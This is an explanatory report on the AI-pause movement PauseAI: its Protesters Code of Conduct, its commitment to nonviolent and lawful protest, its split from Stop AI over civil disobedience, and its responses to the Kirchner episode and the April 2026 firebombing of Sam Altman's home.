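# PauseAI's commitment to nonviolent, lawful protest and its separation from radical tactics

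## What is PauseAI, and what do its rules require of protesters?

PauseAI is an international volunteer movement that campaigns for a halt to the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us* page, he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the risk that AI poses to human existence, and the movement's first public action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Protest has remained central to the movement, and volunteers gathered outside the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in February 2024 and Google DeepMind's London office in June 2025. The French chapter, Pause IA, called a march through Paris from the American embassy to the Chinese one for 14 November 2026.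 Boero (2026) stressed the symbolism of this route in *Une marche pour arrêter la course l’IA va traverser Paris*.

PauseAI's rules require protesters to be nonviolent and to obey the law. The legal requirement excludes the blockades and lock-ons that many other protest movements regard as respectable.

### Aims and structure

On its values page, PauseAI calls for a worldwide halt to work on frontier AI until people know how to make it safe and can keep it under democratic control. In the charter of its federation, dated 26 March 2026, PauseAI (2026) says it is not against technology and seeks a pause until binding international safety standards are in place. It fears that companies will build superintelligent systems, far more capable than any human, before anyone knows how to control them. Da Rui and Fournes, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building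 it*, treat preventing that catastrophe as the goal and a pause secured by treaty as the means. They write that PauseAI would back a better means if one emerged.

Da Rui and Fournes's case for a mass movement helps to explain the rules. They argue that a politician can accept the whole argument about AI risk and still do nothing, because no voters are pressing her to act. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with PauseAI's stance at its conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. On this view, protests show politicians how many people care and how seriously they take the matter. Da Rui and Fournes want PauseAI's protests to look mainstream, and they rule out alliances with anyone they expect to foster violence.

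Maxime Fournes, who describes himself as a former AI engineer and researcher, now runs the organisation as chief executive. Meindertsma, the founder, still has influence as chair of the board, which approves the strategy, the annual budget and major structural changes. According to PauseAI's description of its structure, the board does not intervene in day-to-day operations, and Fournes and a small paid executive team make the daily decisions. Da Rui and Fournes put PauseAI's total spending over three years at under $600,000, across more than 15 countries. A grant from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, allowed PauseAI to advertise four paid positions in 2025.

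PauseAI consists of an international entity, PauseAI Global, and several national groups with legal entities of their own. One of these is PauseAI US, a separate nonprofit in California that Holly Elmore founded and leads as executive director. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) covered it among the groups that faced questions after the April 2026 attack on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. PauseAI US works on media, volunteer groups and grassroots lobbying, and expects most of its effect to come from widening the range of AI policies that people will take seriously.

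PauseAI's *About Us* page lists Elmore among the heads of its national chapters, but Da Rui and Fournes call PauseAI US a distinct entity with its own leadership and approach. In 2026, PauseAI withdrew all support from that leadership. The two organisations called PauseAI have each written rules for protesters, and the rules differ in their details.

### Violence, civil disobedience and lawful protest

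Violence here means using or threatening physical harm, such as punching a security guard or telling an engineer that he will be hurt if he comes to work.

Civil disobedience is open, nonviolent lawbreaking for a political end, usually by protesters who expect to be arrested. Wynd Kaufmyn, for example, went to jail in 2026 after locking OpenAI's doors during a demonstration. IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called her the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. An action like hers can break the law and still meet a strict commitment to nonviolence.

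Lawful protest can still be drastic. Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, described a gap between how urgent the danger seems to AI safety advocates and how willing they are to take drastic measures. PauseAI's commitment to lawful protest usually rules out the second tactic in that title but not the first, because people who bar an entrance with their bodies usually break the law, while a person who refuses food on a public pavement usually does not.

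Which protests are lawful also depends on the country. PauseAI has chapters in Kenya, Nigeria, Serbia and Germany, among other countries, and each country has its own rules on assembly. Where the authorities can ban a gathering outright, protesters who promise to obey the law give up much more than they would in London.

### The Protesters Code of Conduct

PauseAI's main rules for demonstrations are in its Protesters Code of Conduct, eight commitments that each participant makes in the first person. Some version of the code is nearly as old as the movement. An early PauseAI protests page, which lists the 12 February 2024 demonstration at OpenAI as upcoming, has a section for a code of conduct. So PauseAI had rules of some kind before the founding of Stop AI, the group that later took up civil disobedience, although the wording may have changed since.

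The first commitment in PauseAI's published code is nonviolence. Protesters promise to stay peaceful, to avoid "any form of physical or verbal aggression", and not to provoke anyone else into it. This is broader than the ordinary meaning of nonviolence because it includes verbal aggression, which the code doesn't define. Organisers could reasonably disagree about whether a crowd chanting "shame on you" at employees is being verbally aggressive. The second commitment, respect, settles some of the doubtful cases. It forbids offensive language and derogatory remarks towards anyone, including police and bystanders, so an insult would breach the code even if nobody considered it violent.

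The code that protesters agree to gives only a strategic reason for its nonviolence pledge: "Violence is the quickest way to undermine our message and jeopardize our cause." A reader could ask what would become of the pledge if that claim turned out to be false. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* adds a moral reason. It calls the attacks on Altman and his home "morally wrong" as well as contrary to the organisation's aims, a judgment that holds whether or not violence works.

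In the sixth commitment, protesters accept responsibility for complying with local, regional and national laws. This is the commitment that excludes civil disobedience, though the code never uses the term. The wording is a little softer than the pledge of nonviolence, and it also serves as notice that protesters are responsible for their own legal troubles. But it makes no exception for unjust laws or emergencies, so a blockade would violate it.

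Protesters agree to follow police officers' instructions "as long as they do not conflict with my rights or safety". Under this exception, a protester can refuse an order to step into moving traffic, or to leave a spot where she has a right to stand, without breaching the code. The exception does not allow her to chain herself to a door. Refusing an order may still carry some risk, since disobeying a lawful police order is an offence in many places, so the exception is most useful when the order is dangerous or the officer had no power to give it.

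The code also requires protesters to report danger and misconduct. They must immediately report hazards and threatening behaviour to the organisers or the police under the third commitment, safety. The seventh, responsibility, requires them to report any violation of the code to the organisers or another suitable authority, which, taken literally, includes rude remarks as well as threats.

The remaining commitments are more about the movement's character. Protesters promise to welcome people of different backgrounds and to show solidarity, which includes avoiding actions or statements that could damage PauseAI's reputation. That clause is broad enough to cover much that no other rule mentions. Under the last commitment, "action over doom," protesters should talk constructively about solutions, in the hope that a less despairing crowd will attract more people.

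### Who enforces the rules

The Protesters Code does not list penalties. Those are in the community-wide Code of Conduct, which PauseAI applies to its events, online platforms and forums. Most of that code deals with how members treat each other. It forbids harassment, intimidation, name-calling, singling people out for ridicule, and physical or verbal threats. It counts sharing someone's private information as a threat.

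Anyone who sees a violation should write to the Designated Safeguarding Contact, a named person who handles complaints. Under PauseAI's safeguarding protocol, which expressly covers protests, the contact assesses whether there is an immediate risk, decides whether to involve the police and keeps a confidential record. Possible responses range from an informal conversation or reminder, through a formal warning, agreed conditions on behaviour, removal from an event and temporary suspension, to a permanent ban from all PauseAI spaces and referral to the authorities. The contact can also suspend someone while looking into a complaint, without finding them at fault. PauseAI promises discretion to those who report, but says it may share information without their consent where there is a risk of serious harm or unlawful conduct.

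The written system is fairly complete but has a couple of gaps. Complaints about the safeguarding contact or a senior leader should go to an outside adviser or board contact, but the published text has "to be confirmed" instead of a name. The safeguarding contact or a deputy has to attend in person only when an event lasts more than one day. Few protests last that long, so organisers at a typical demonstration have to deal with trouble themselves and report it afterwards.

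The Protesters Code also covers only conduct during a protest, and the community code covers only PauseAI's own spaces. As written, neither applies to what a member posts from a personal account when no protest is taking place.

PauseAI also asks its volunteers to sign an agreement. According to its *Growth strategy*, people become members by filling in a form, and formally become volunteers once they have found a team and signed the agreement. A notice seeking web developers for PauseAI reminds applicants to sign it. Passers-by who join a march have signed nothing, so with them the organisers have to rely on the Protesters Code and their own authority.

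### How PauseAI US runs a protest

PauseAI US said in a public statement in November 2025 that its volunteers must sign an agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law, both of which it calls core values of its mission. The statement circulated alongside WIRED's report of a threat against OpenAI's staff. It summarises the agreement without giving its text, so the exact promise and the penalty for breaking it remain unclear.

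The rest of the statement is more concrete than anything in PauseAI's codes. PauseAI US says the aim is "to deliver a moral message, never a threat." Organisers consult the authorities and the site's security staff about each protest. They inspect signs and sometimes reject those with words or pictures, such as blood, that could suggest violence even by accident. They do not allow exaggerated or figurative language that someone could take for a threat. They also assign a volunteer to make sure protesters do not obstruct the pavement.

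PauseAI therefore judges signs by how a stranger might read them, regardless of what the person holding them intends. This is a demanding standard for a group whose message is that AI companies are putting the whole world at risk, and it rules out some vivid imagery. It also means organisers don't have to guess what anyone meant. This account comes from PauseAI itself, which had every reason to look careful when it issued it. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an attendee's account of the group's conference, which included sign-making, lobbying training and a protest, offers a little outside support. The attendee was pleasantly surprised by how reasonable the strategy was, and gave nonviolence as one example.

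Suppose a protester at a PauseAI US demonstration outside an AI company wants to stand in the company's doorway with a placard showing a bloodstained hand. The organisers who check signs would stop the placard because an employee inside could see it as a threat, even if the protester meant it as a comment on the company's guilt. Standing in the doorway would be a problem whatever the placard showed. PauseAI US says its leadership refused to allow illegal actions, including blocking exits, so the protester would be breaking the promise to follow the law. The volunteer in charge of the pavement would probably intervene first, and if the protester refused to move, the company's guards or the police could take over.

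Blocking the doorway at a PauseAI protest in Europe would have the same result, under the sixth commitment of the Protesters Code. The exception would not cover a police order to move either, since the volunteer has no general right to block a private entrance. The placard is harder to judge because no rule in PauseAI's codes mentions blood. To reject it, an organiser would have to argue that the image is aggressive or harms the movement's reputation, and another organiser might allow it. If the volunteer then shouted a threat at an employee, she would breach both the pledge of nonviolence and the community code, and the safeguarding contact could ban her permanently and refer the case to the police.

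### Is nonviolence one of PauseAI's listed values?

As of 28 May 2026, the PauseAI values page listed eight values, including honesty, transparency, staying out of partisan politics and a relaxed attitude to using AI tools. Nonviolence was not among them. The closest the page came was a remark on culture that members need to be extra careful not to look crazy, since outsiders often dismiss the movement's concerns as crazy. A link at the bottom led to the Protesters Code.

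A few months later, a commenter in the LessWrong thread *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* tried to explain why Meindertsma objects to attacks on people's character. The commenter suggested that such attacks are less rigorous, less inclusive and may lead to violence, and cited numbers 3, 9 and 1 in PauseAI's statement of values. If the numbers follow the order of the reasons, number 1 is nonviolence. The commenter must have had a different text in mind from the May page, which had no numbering and no ninth entry. PauseAI's announcement, which participants quote in the thread, also refers to "our fundamental commitment to nonviolence".

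Another participant in the thread uses 4 September 2026 as a cut-off for past conduct, which suggests a date around then. PauseAI therefore probably rewrote its values between the end of May and early September 2026, after the attack on Altman's home and before or during the break with PauseAI US. The numbered list may also have been a separate document that already existed in May, since the March charter refers to a common set of values across the federation. The difference matters little for protesters, because the Protesters Code already required nonviolence. It matters more for organisers and spokespeople, because the code covers demonstrations but not their posts and interviews.

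## Why does PauseAI reject civil disobedience as well as violence?

PauseAI's leaders believe that the movement would lose its credibility with the politicians it hopes to persuade if it broke the law. In 2024, two of its more committed activists left because they disagreed and wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors.

### The break with Stop AI's founders

On 12 February 2024, PauseAI US and a small group called No AGI protested together outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Sam Kirchner ran No AGI, whose name refers to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most mental tasks. VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI* reported that OpenAI had recently dropped a ban on military uses of its products, and that the organisers demanded in the event's description that it end its relationship with the Pentagon. PauseAI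 US later said that it did most of the organising and that the protest followed its rules on legality and nonviolence, in a statement reproduced alongside WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*.

The two groups already had different aims. Kirchner told VentureBeat that nobody should be building AGI, while PauseAI would accept it if developers could make it safe. The Decoder's *Pause AI and No AGI activists protest against AGI outside OpenAI office* reported this difference at the time. The groups could still protest together, but a disagreement over tactics ended the collaboration. PauseAI US says its leadership refused to let Kirchner and another activist, Guido Reichstadter, carry out illegal actions such as chaining themselves to OpenAI's doors and blocking the exit. Elmore told Fortune in 2026, "I kicked them out." The two men founded Stop AI, which uses civil disobedience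 to push for a permanent ban on superintelligent AI.

Reichstadter gave a gentler account to Morgan (2026), who wrote that he met Kirchner through PauseAI and that the two bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI did not allow. Her account doesn't mention an expulsion. In the interview *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, Reichstadter described Stop AI's core founding principle in terms of its aims: superintelligence is too dangerous ever to build. These accounts are reasonably consistent. Kirchner already had his own group by February 2024, so he may have had little role left in PauseAI to be expelled from, and everyone agrees that PauseAI rejected lawbreaking.

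Neither founder is still in Stop AI. Morgan wrote that Reichstadter left in August 2025 amid internal disputes, while Stop AI says it removed both men that year.

### The case for staying within the law

PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says that most people already want AI to slow down, so a lack of public support isn't what is preventing a pause. If that is right, the movement needs to organise people who already care rather than shock others into caring. Many of those who already care would never join a group that expects its members to get arrested.

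Stop AI accepts the same premise and cites polls to support it. In one 2023 survey by the AI Policy Institute, 63% of Americans said regulators should actively try to prevent superintelligent AI. But Remmelt Ellen, then an organiser for Stop AI, pointed out in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024) that clicking an answer in a poll takes little commitment, and he expected that most Americans did not yet feel strongly. The concern is probably widespread but shallow, so PauseAI can try to organise it while Stop AI tries to deepen it by showing how much some people will sacrifice.

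PauseAI's argument also concerns how protest affects politicians. In PauseAI's 2026 strategy paper, da Rui and Fournes borrow a model from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who held that movements impress political leaders through worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Lawful protest can show all four. Civil disobedience shows more commitment than a march, but it may reduce the numbers and make participants look less worthy to a cautious legislator. Meindertsma has said that PauseAI got most of its results through volunteers quietly lobbying politicians, and that protests help by giving the lobbyists a recognisable name. In 2025, 60 British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. This is evidence that politicians will listen to a lawful group, but not that they would have ignored a group with a few arrests.

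The argument depends most on the claim that lawbreaking destroys credibility. Da Rui and Fournes list association with "violent or illegal factions" among the ways their movement could fail, and they call the damage catastrophic unless PauseAI acts fast. They also say that parts of the AI industry are trying to portray local opponents of data centres as saboteurs or foreign plants. A blockade would make it easier to accuse PauseAI of the same thing. It would also make dialogue with the industry harder. In *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*, PauseAI says it works to bring industry, politicians and citizens into the discussion, and that some of its own staff used to work in the industry. An engineer who might be open to leaving an AI company is less likely to talk to protesters who have just blockaded her workplace.

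All of this is plausible, but most of it is a prediction about how other people will react. A movement that chose to obey the law because of such a prediction might stop obeying it if the prediction proved wrong.

### Is the objection one of principle?

Some PauseAI members were asking for more disruption within months of the break. Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* quotes a May 2024 WIRED article reporting that members were using the group's Discord server to discuss sit-ins. When one member asked whether sit-ins or chained doors would be too disruptive, the reply was "Probably not." PauseAI's leaders said they were not considering such tactics at the time.

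Meindertsma gave two reasons. He thought more disruptive action was not justified at the moment, and he hoped it would never become necessary. He also said he didn't feel like "the type of person to lead a movement that isn't completely legal." The first reason depends on circumstances and the second on his temperament, so neither amounts to saying that civil disobedience is wrong. Taken literally, his remarks leave open that disruption could become justified one day and that somebody else should then lead it.

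Elmore gave WIRED a different reason. She said that PauseAI's tactics were very moderate and that she wanted it to be "the moderate base for a lot of organizations in this space." She was sure that PauseAI would never condone violence, but she wanted it to go further and be "very trustworthy". This role assumes that other groups will be less moderate, so her argument is about what PauseAI should do, not what every activist should do. She also called herself a utilitarian who ultimately thinks about consequences, but said that the injustice of companies acting without people's consent drives her activism.

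Her later language is firmer. The PauseAI US statement of November 2025 calls following the law a core value, and in April 2026 she told Fortune that her lobbying in Washington was "democratic change through democratic means". That is closer to a principle. If activists object that AI companies are imposing a risk on people who never agreed to it, they should be wary of imposing their own will through obstruction. But she was speaking days after the attack on Altman's home, when she had good reason to stress the contrast between her methods and violence.

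PauseAI itself acknowledged in its September 2025 newsletter that it's difficult to know which tactics work best. Its objection to lawbreaking therefore looks like a firm policy based on a strategic judgment rather than on the moral grounds it gives for rejecting violence.

### The four roles in PauseAI's strategy paper

Da Rui and Fournes use a scheme from the American activist Bill Moyer to explain PauseAI's place in the wider movement. Moyer argued in his Movement Action Plan that lasting movements need people in four roles, and that a movement tends to stall if one role is missing or crowds out the others.

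Citizens treat concern about the problem as normal for a sensible person. For AI, the paper puts science communicators and worried experts in this group. Reformers work inside institutions, briefing officials and drafting policy, as the advocacy group ControlAI does. Change agents organise ordinary citizens and try to win over the majority. Rebels force the issue onto the public agenda through opposition and defiance.

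PauseAI claims the role of change agent. Da Rui and Fournes expect most readers to see it as a rebel because it holds protests, but they say those protests are not acts of rebellion. They argue that a change agent who looks like a rebel loses credibility and makes it harder for ordinary citizens to join. This explains why PauseAI might refuse to block a door even if blocking doors sometimes works, since that role should fall to someone else.

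The paper doesn't entirely support that conclusion. It says that the different niches, including radical activists who stretch the range of acceptable opinion, need each other. Yet it identifies the rebels in AI with general anti-AI sentiment and warns of an inflammatory and occasionally violent ethos. Moyer's effective rebel was a nonviolent protester who might well break the law, and he counted violence and property destruction among the ways to play the role badly. Stop AI's sit-ins are much closer to the effective version of that role than to the ineffective one.

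PauseAI's rule on dissociation is narrower than its rule on its own conduct. PauseAI promises to dissociate itself publicly from anyone who advocates violence. If one group held a sit-in at an AI company's gate and another called on people to burn a data centre, PauseAI would have to denounce the second but not the first. It could still decline to work with the first group, because the paper also rules out allies whose tactics undermine PauseAI's long-term aims.

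### Stop AI's case for blockades

Stop AI also pledges, in its published proposal, never to turn violent and to condemn anyone who does. It differs from PauseAI over how much time is left. If AGI could arrive within a year or two and cause human extinction, a reputation for good behaviour may not have time to help, and a criminal record matters little. Stop AI concedes in the proposal that peaceful civil disobedience may fail, but considers it worth trying if the alternative is death. In *Alistair's Shortform*, Alistair similarly asked why members of the effective altruism community, many of whom take such forecasts seriously, weren't engaging in direct action.

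Ellen set out the plan before a sit-in on 21 October 2024. Protesters would block OpenAI's gate, return after each arrest, and continue until the authorities held them in custody. At trial they would plead necessity, the defence that a person broke the law in an emergency to prevent a greater harm. Ellen thought that if a jury agreed, the protesters might win the legal freedom to keep blocking the entrance. He expected the blockade to be a persistent nuisance to OpenAI and to show the worried public that it could act, but he did not expect a few people to stop AI development by themselves.

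Even sympathisers had mixed reactions. In the LessWrong discussion of *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, one commenter respected the action but wished Stop AI had not tied it to the claim that extinction is more than 99% likely. The commenter wrote that natural supporters in PauseAI would now have to say they disagreed. That objection concerns the message, and a more careful group could have blocked the same gate without making that claim.

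On 22 February 2025, Stop AI protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business*, police told them they could keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* counted three arrests, including Reichstadter's. He kept returning, and in December 2025 he went to jail for allegedly violating a judge's order to stay away from OpenAI. In an announcement quoted in KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, he said he would continue and wrote of drawing a line to end the race to superintelligence.

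Wynd Kaufmyn, a 68-year-old retired professor, was the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco. The jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts, even though the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for the defence. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* quotes her lawyer as saying that the judge then dismissed the count of interfering with a business because of free-speech concerns. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven from 14 August 2026, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

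This went badly as a legal strategy. The verdict did not give anyone permission to keep blocking doors, and Kaufmyn said Stop AI was already shifting its attention from AI companies to the legislators in City Hall, whom PauseAI would have advised it to approach first. It worked better as publicity, because Democracy Now! broadcast Kaufmyn speaking from the county jail, and few people who protest lawfully get that kind of coverage. The idea has also persisted. Police arrested protesters at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public (Katsuyama, 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*).

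Stop AI's historical examples are uneven evidence for civil disobedience. Its proposal credits the British group Just Stop Oil, which blocked roads and company entrances, with winning its demand for no new oil and gas licences. But the Labour Party had promised this in its manifesto before winning the 2024 election, so it is hard to tell how much the roadblocks contributed. The proposal also relies on research by Erica Chenoweth, who found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones and that those which mobilised 3.5% of a population rarely failed. These were mostly campaigns to overthrow governments or expel occupiers, however, and 3.5% of Americans is roughly 12 million people. Many of the nonviolent campaigns also broke the law, so the finding supports nonviolence, which Stop AI and PauseAI both accept, but can't settle their disagreement over whether protesters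 should also obey the law.

The civil rights movement is a better precedent. Stop AI's organisers have pointed to the Children's March of 1963, when police in Birmingham, Alabama, turned dogs and fire hoses on young marchers. Reichstadter argued in his interview that a civil rights protest had changed how a whole country saw the issue and led directly to the Civil Rights Act. Civil disobedience worked there partly because the police response exposed the injustice the marchers were protesting. Outside OpenAI, by contrast, the officers offered the protesters a spot on the pavement, and a bystander who sees someone arrested for trespass learns very little about whether AI is dangerous.

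### Hunger strikes

A hunger strike lets an activist make a drastic sacrifice without breaking the law or stopping anyone from going to work. Reichstadter began one outside Anthropic's headquarters at the start of September 2025 and lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he wanted the company to stop endangering lives through AI development and to use its resources to halt the race through international negotiations. Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a strike outside Google DeepMind's London office on 5 September, and Denys Sheremet flew in from Amsterdam to join him two days later. Neither company responded, according to Morgan, but the press covered the strikes.

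PauseAI told its subscribers that it was not behind the strikes and that the three men were acting on their own behalf. It also expressed "a huge amount of respect" for people willing to do uncomfortable things to warn the public, and hoped the heads of both companies would come out and explain themselves. Police had arrested one of the three at OpenAI seven months earlier, and Elmore says she had kicked him out. PauseAI was evidently willing to praise a lawful act by someone who had also committed unlawful ones.

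Elliot Callender, who is 22, began another hunger strike in November 2026 and started posting daily updates from outside Anthropic's headquarters on 23 November. His main demand is that Anthropic stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves. *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026) reported that Callender also wants the company to stop developing AI altogether and put at least 80% of its cash and revenue into lobbying for a treaty. He was still fasting on 2 December, his tenth day by Pho's count. With its 2025 position of respect without sponsorship, PauseAI avoids the hard question of whether a movement that promises to look after its volunteers should encourage a young man to risk his health.

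### Evidence from other movements

Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's radical groups help or hurt its moderate ones. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested for it in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments, one about animal rights and one about climate change, with 2,772 participants in total. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The researchers varied the second group's tactics and agenda. When that group used radical tactics such as property destruction or violence, participants supported the moderate group more. The moderate group seemed more reasonable by comparison, although nothing about it had changed. A radical agenda alone did not have this effect.

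This counts against PauseAI's fear of being discredited by association, since it suggests that Stop AI's blockades might even help PauseAI. But it gives Stop AI no reason to expect popularity for itself. In *Does Violent Protest Backfire?* (2018), the same three researchers showed 800 people accounts of a clash between white nationalists and anti-racist counter-protesters. When the anti-racists used violence, participants found them less reasonable and supported them less, and support for the white nationalists rose. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Chloe Kovacheff studied a wider range of tactics, including blocking highways, and found across six experiments that more extreme protests reduced support for the movements that used them. This is the closest thing to direct evidence for PauseAI's decision not to hold its own blockades.

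Markus Ostarek and colleagues studied a real protest in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25 motorway around London in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, and to support it more. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from about 50% to 53%. The tactic was illegal but nonviolent, so the study is a better match for Stop AI than an experiment about property destruction. But the rise was small, and the study had no comparison group that missed the news, so something else could have caused part of it.

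Together, these results favour something like Elmore's "moderate base". PauseAI should keep its own protests lawful but need not worry too much if another group blocks a door. I would put less weight on the second part of that advice than the first.

The contrast works only if people can tell the moderates from the radicals. Participants in the experiments read about two clearly separate factions, and Friends of the Earth had been a household name in Britain for decades. PauseAI and Stop AI are young, little known and similarly named. After the attack on Altman's home, in which neither group was involved, Fortune introduced them to its readers together.

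The studies also measured public opinion, but PauseAI's strategy depends on legislators and people in the industry, who may be quicker than the public to shun a group associated with lawbreakers. The studies cannot test Stop AI's boldest claim, that a small group could stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. So far, police have ended its blockades by cutting the chains.

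## How did PauseAI respond to the Stop AI episode and the attack on Sam Altman's home?

PauseAI and PauseAI US condemned violence without qualification in both cases and stressed how little they had to do with the men involved. PauseAI US issued a statement in November 2025, when OpenAI feared an attack by Sam Kirchner, the Stop AI cofounder whom Elmore says she had kicked out. PauseAI issued one in April 2026, after police arrested a user of its public chat server over the firebombing of Altman's home. Most of what the two groups said is consistent with other accounts.

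### Kirchner's disappearance

The Stop AI episode began on Sunday 16 November 2025, when Kirchner argued with other members about the wording of messages for a demonstration. Matthew Hall, whom the group had elected leader less than three weeks earlier, said Kirchner confronted him that evening, demanded access to the group's money and, when he refused, punched him several times in the head. Wynd Kaufmyn, the Stop AI organiser who later went to jail over the OpenAI blockade, did not see this but went to the hospital with Hall.

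Hall said Kirchner was apologetic the next morning but had lost faith in peaceful protest, and quoted him as saying, "The nonviolence ship has sailed for me." Stop AI expelled him. Members also called the police, without result.

Kirchner then missed a court hearing over the February blockade. Before dawn on Friday 21 November, he posted on X that he was no longer part of Stop AI. That morning, members found his West Oakland home unlocked and empty, and they warned the police again, as well as the major AI companies. Just before 11 a.m., according to WIRED, San Francisco police received a 911 call about a man making threats near OpenAI's offices. OpenAI told employees to stay inside, showed them three pictures of the suspect, and advised them to remove their badges when leaving and not to wear the company's logo. Stop AI publicly identified the suspect as Kirchner the next day, according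 to Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*.

It is less clear how dangerous Kirchner was. Callers told the police that he had threatened to go to several OpenAI offices and "murder people", Fortune reported, and an officer on the police radio said he might have bought weapons. But Stop AI said it knew of no specific threat, and that when last in touch with him, on the Thursday evening, it did not think he had a weapon or any means of getting one. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff during the lockdown that there was no sign of "active threat activity". Transformer wrote that Kirchner had assaulted a member who stopped him from trying to buy weapons. That goes further than Stop AI's statement, which said that the dispute was about money and that the victim feared what Kirchner might buy with it.

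The lockdown, the expulsion and the disappearance are established. The assault and the threats are allegations by people who knew Kirchner, and no court has tested them. Some of his friends suspected that he had gone camping, because he took his bicycle and left his phone and laptop behind. He was still missing in April 2026. During Kaufmyn's trial later that year, Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reported that nobody in the group had seen him since he disappeared. At a livestreamed press conference, Kaufmyn pleaded with him to get in touch.

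### The statements of November 2025

PauseAI US began its response by saying that PauseAI "condemns violence and threats of violence categorically". Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who blames groups like PauseAI for radicalising young people, nonetheless said of Elmore's appearance in a 2024 documentary that "she's never advocating violence".

PauseAI US also called Stop AI "a completely separate organization". This is correct, but both of Stop AI's founders had been involved in PauseAI. PauseAI US partly acknowledged this in its statement when it explained why the two men had founded Stop AI. But it didn't describe Kirchner's role in PauseAI, and it introduced him mainly as the organiser of No AGI. Elmore's later remark about kicking them out implies a closer relationship than the statement described.

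PauseAI US also claimed that PauseAI had not worked with Stop AI since Stop AI was founded. Transformer mentions only one joint protest with Kirchner, in 2024, which is consistent with the February demonstration with No AGI. The distinction between No AGI and Stop AI is somewhat unclear, since Transformer traces Stop AI's origins to a No AGI hashtag. But PauseAI US disclosed the February protest in the same statement, which was honest and also sensible, because anyone searching for Kirchner's name could have found the press coverage.

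PauseAI US wrote most of this in the name of "PauseAI", as if speaking for the whole movement. PauseAI Global does not appear to have published its own formal statement, but its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told a journalist that people at PauseAI's protests stand in one place and perhaps speak a message, without blocking streets or keeping anyone from work. Elmore described the same policy, and the two organisations had no visible disagreement about violence at this point.

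Stop AI also affirmed nonviolence. It said Kirchner had "betrayed our core values", disavowed his actions and wished no harm to anyone, including people developing superintelligent AI. It had to give the public far more information than PauseAI US did because Kirchner was its cofounder. City Journal accused Stop AI of supplying a moral rationale for violence but gave it credit for alerting the police and publicising the disappearance. The two groups' statements were alike in their commitment to nonviolence, but PauseAI US also promised to obey the law and had parted with Kirchner long before the crisis.

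Stop AI ended its statement by telling Kirchner that he hadn't yet "crossed a line you can't come back from", and signed off with "We will NEVER pause. We WILL win." A commenter in an Effective Altruism Forum thread that reproduced the WIRED report found the slogan "really inappropriate" on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. The commenter also objected to the idea that Kirchner could come back, saying that his time working on AI issues had to be over. Someone else replied that Stop AI presumably meant he had not harmed anyone yet, but that is hard to reconcile with the assault Stop AI had just described.

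The appeal to Kirchner is easier to defend than the slogan. If Stop AI thought he might be about to hurt someone, telling him he still had a way back gave him a reason not to. The slogan didn't help him and could only have unsettled an engineer who had spent the afternoon indoors.

### The attack of 10 April 2026

At about 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco and set an outside gate on fire. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who had written about the risk AI poses to humanity, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). The authorities say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to smash the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down.

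The U.S. Attorney's Office alleged in *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) that the Texas man charged in the attack had travelled to California to kill the AI company's chief executive. Prosecutors also say he was carrying a document with the names and addresses of AI executives. It had a section on "our impending extinction", according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Slashdot's *WSJ Reports on 'Hard-line Activists Ramping Up for the War With AI'* (2026).

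Moreno-Gama faces eight state charges, including two counts of attempted murder, and two federal charges. One federal charge, attempting to destroy property with explosives, carries between five and 20 years in prison, according to Courthouse News. The other is possession of an unregistered firearm. The law cited in the criminal complaint (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) counts an incendiary device as a firearm.

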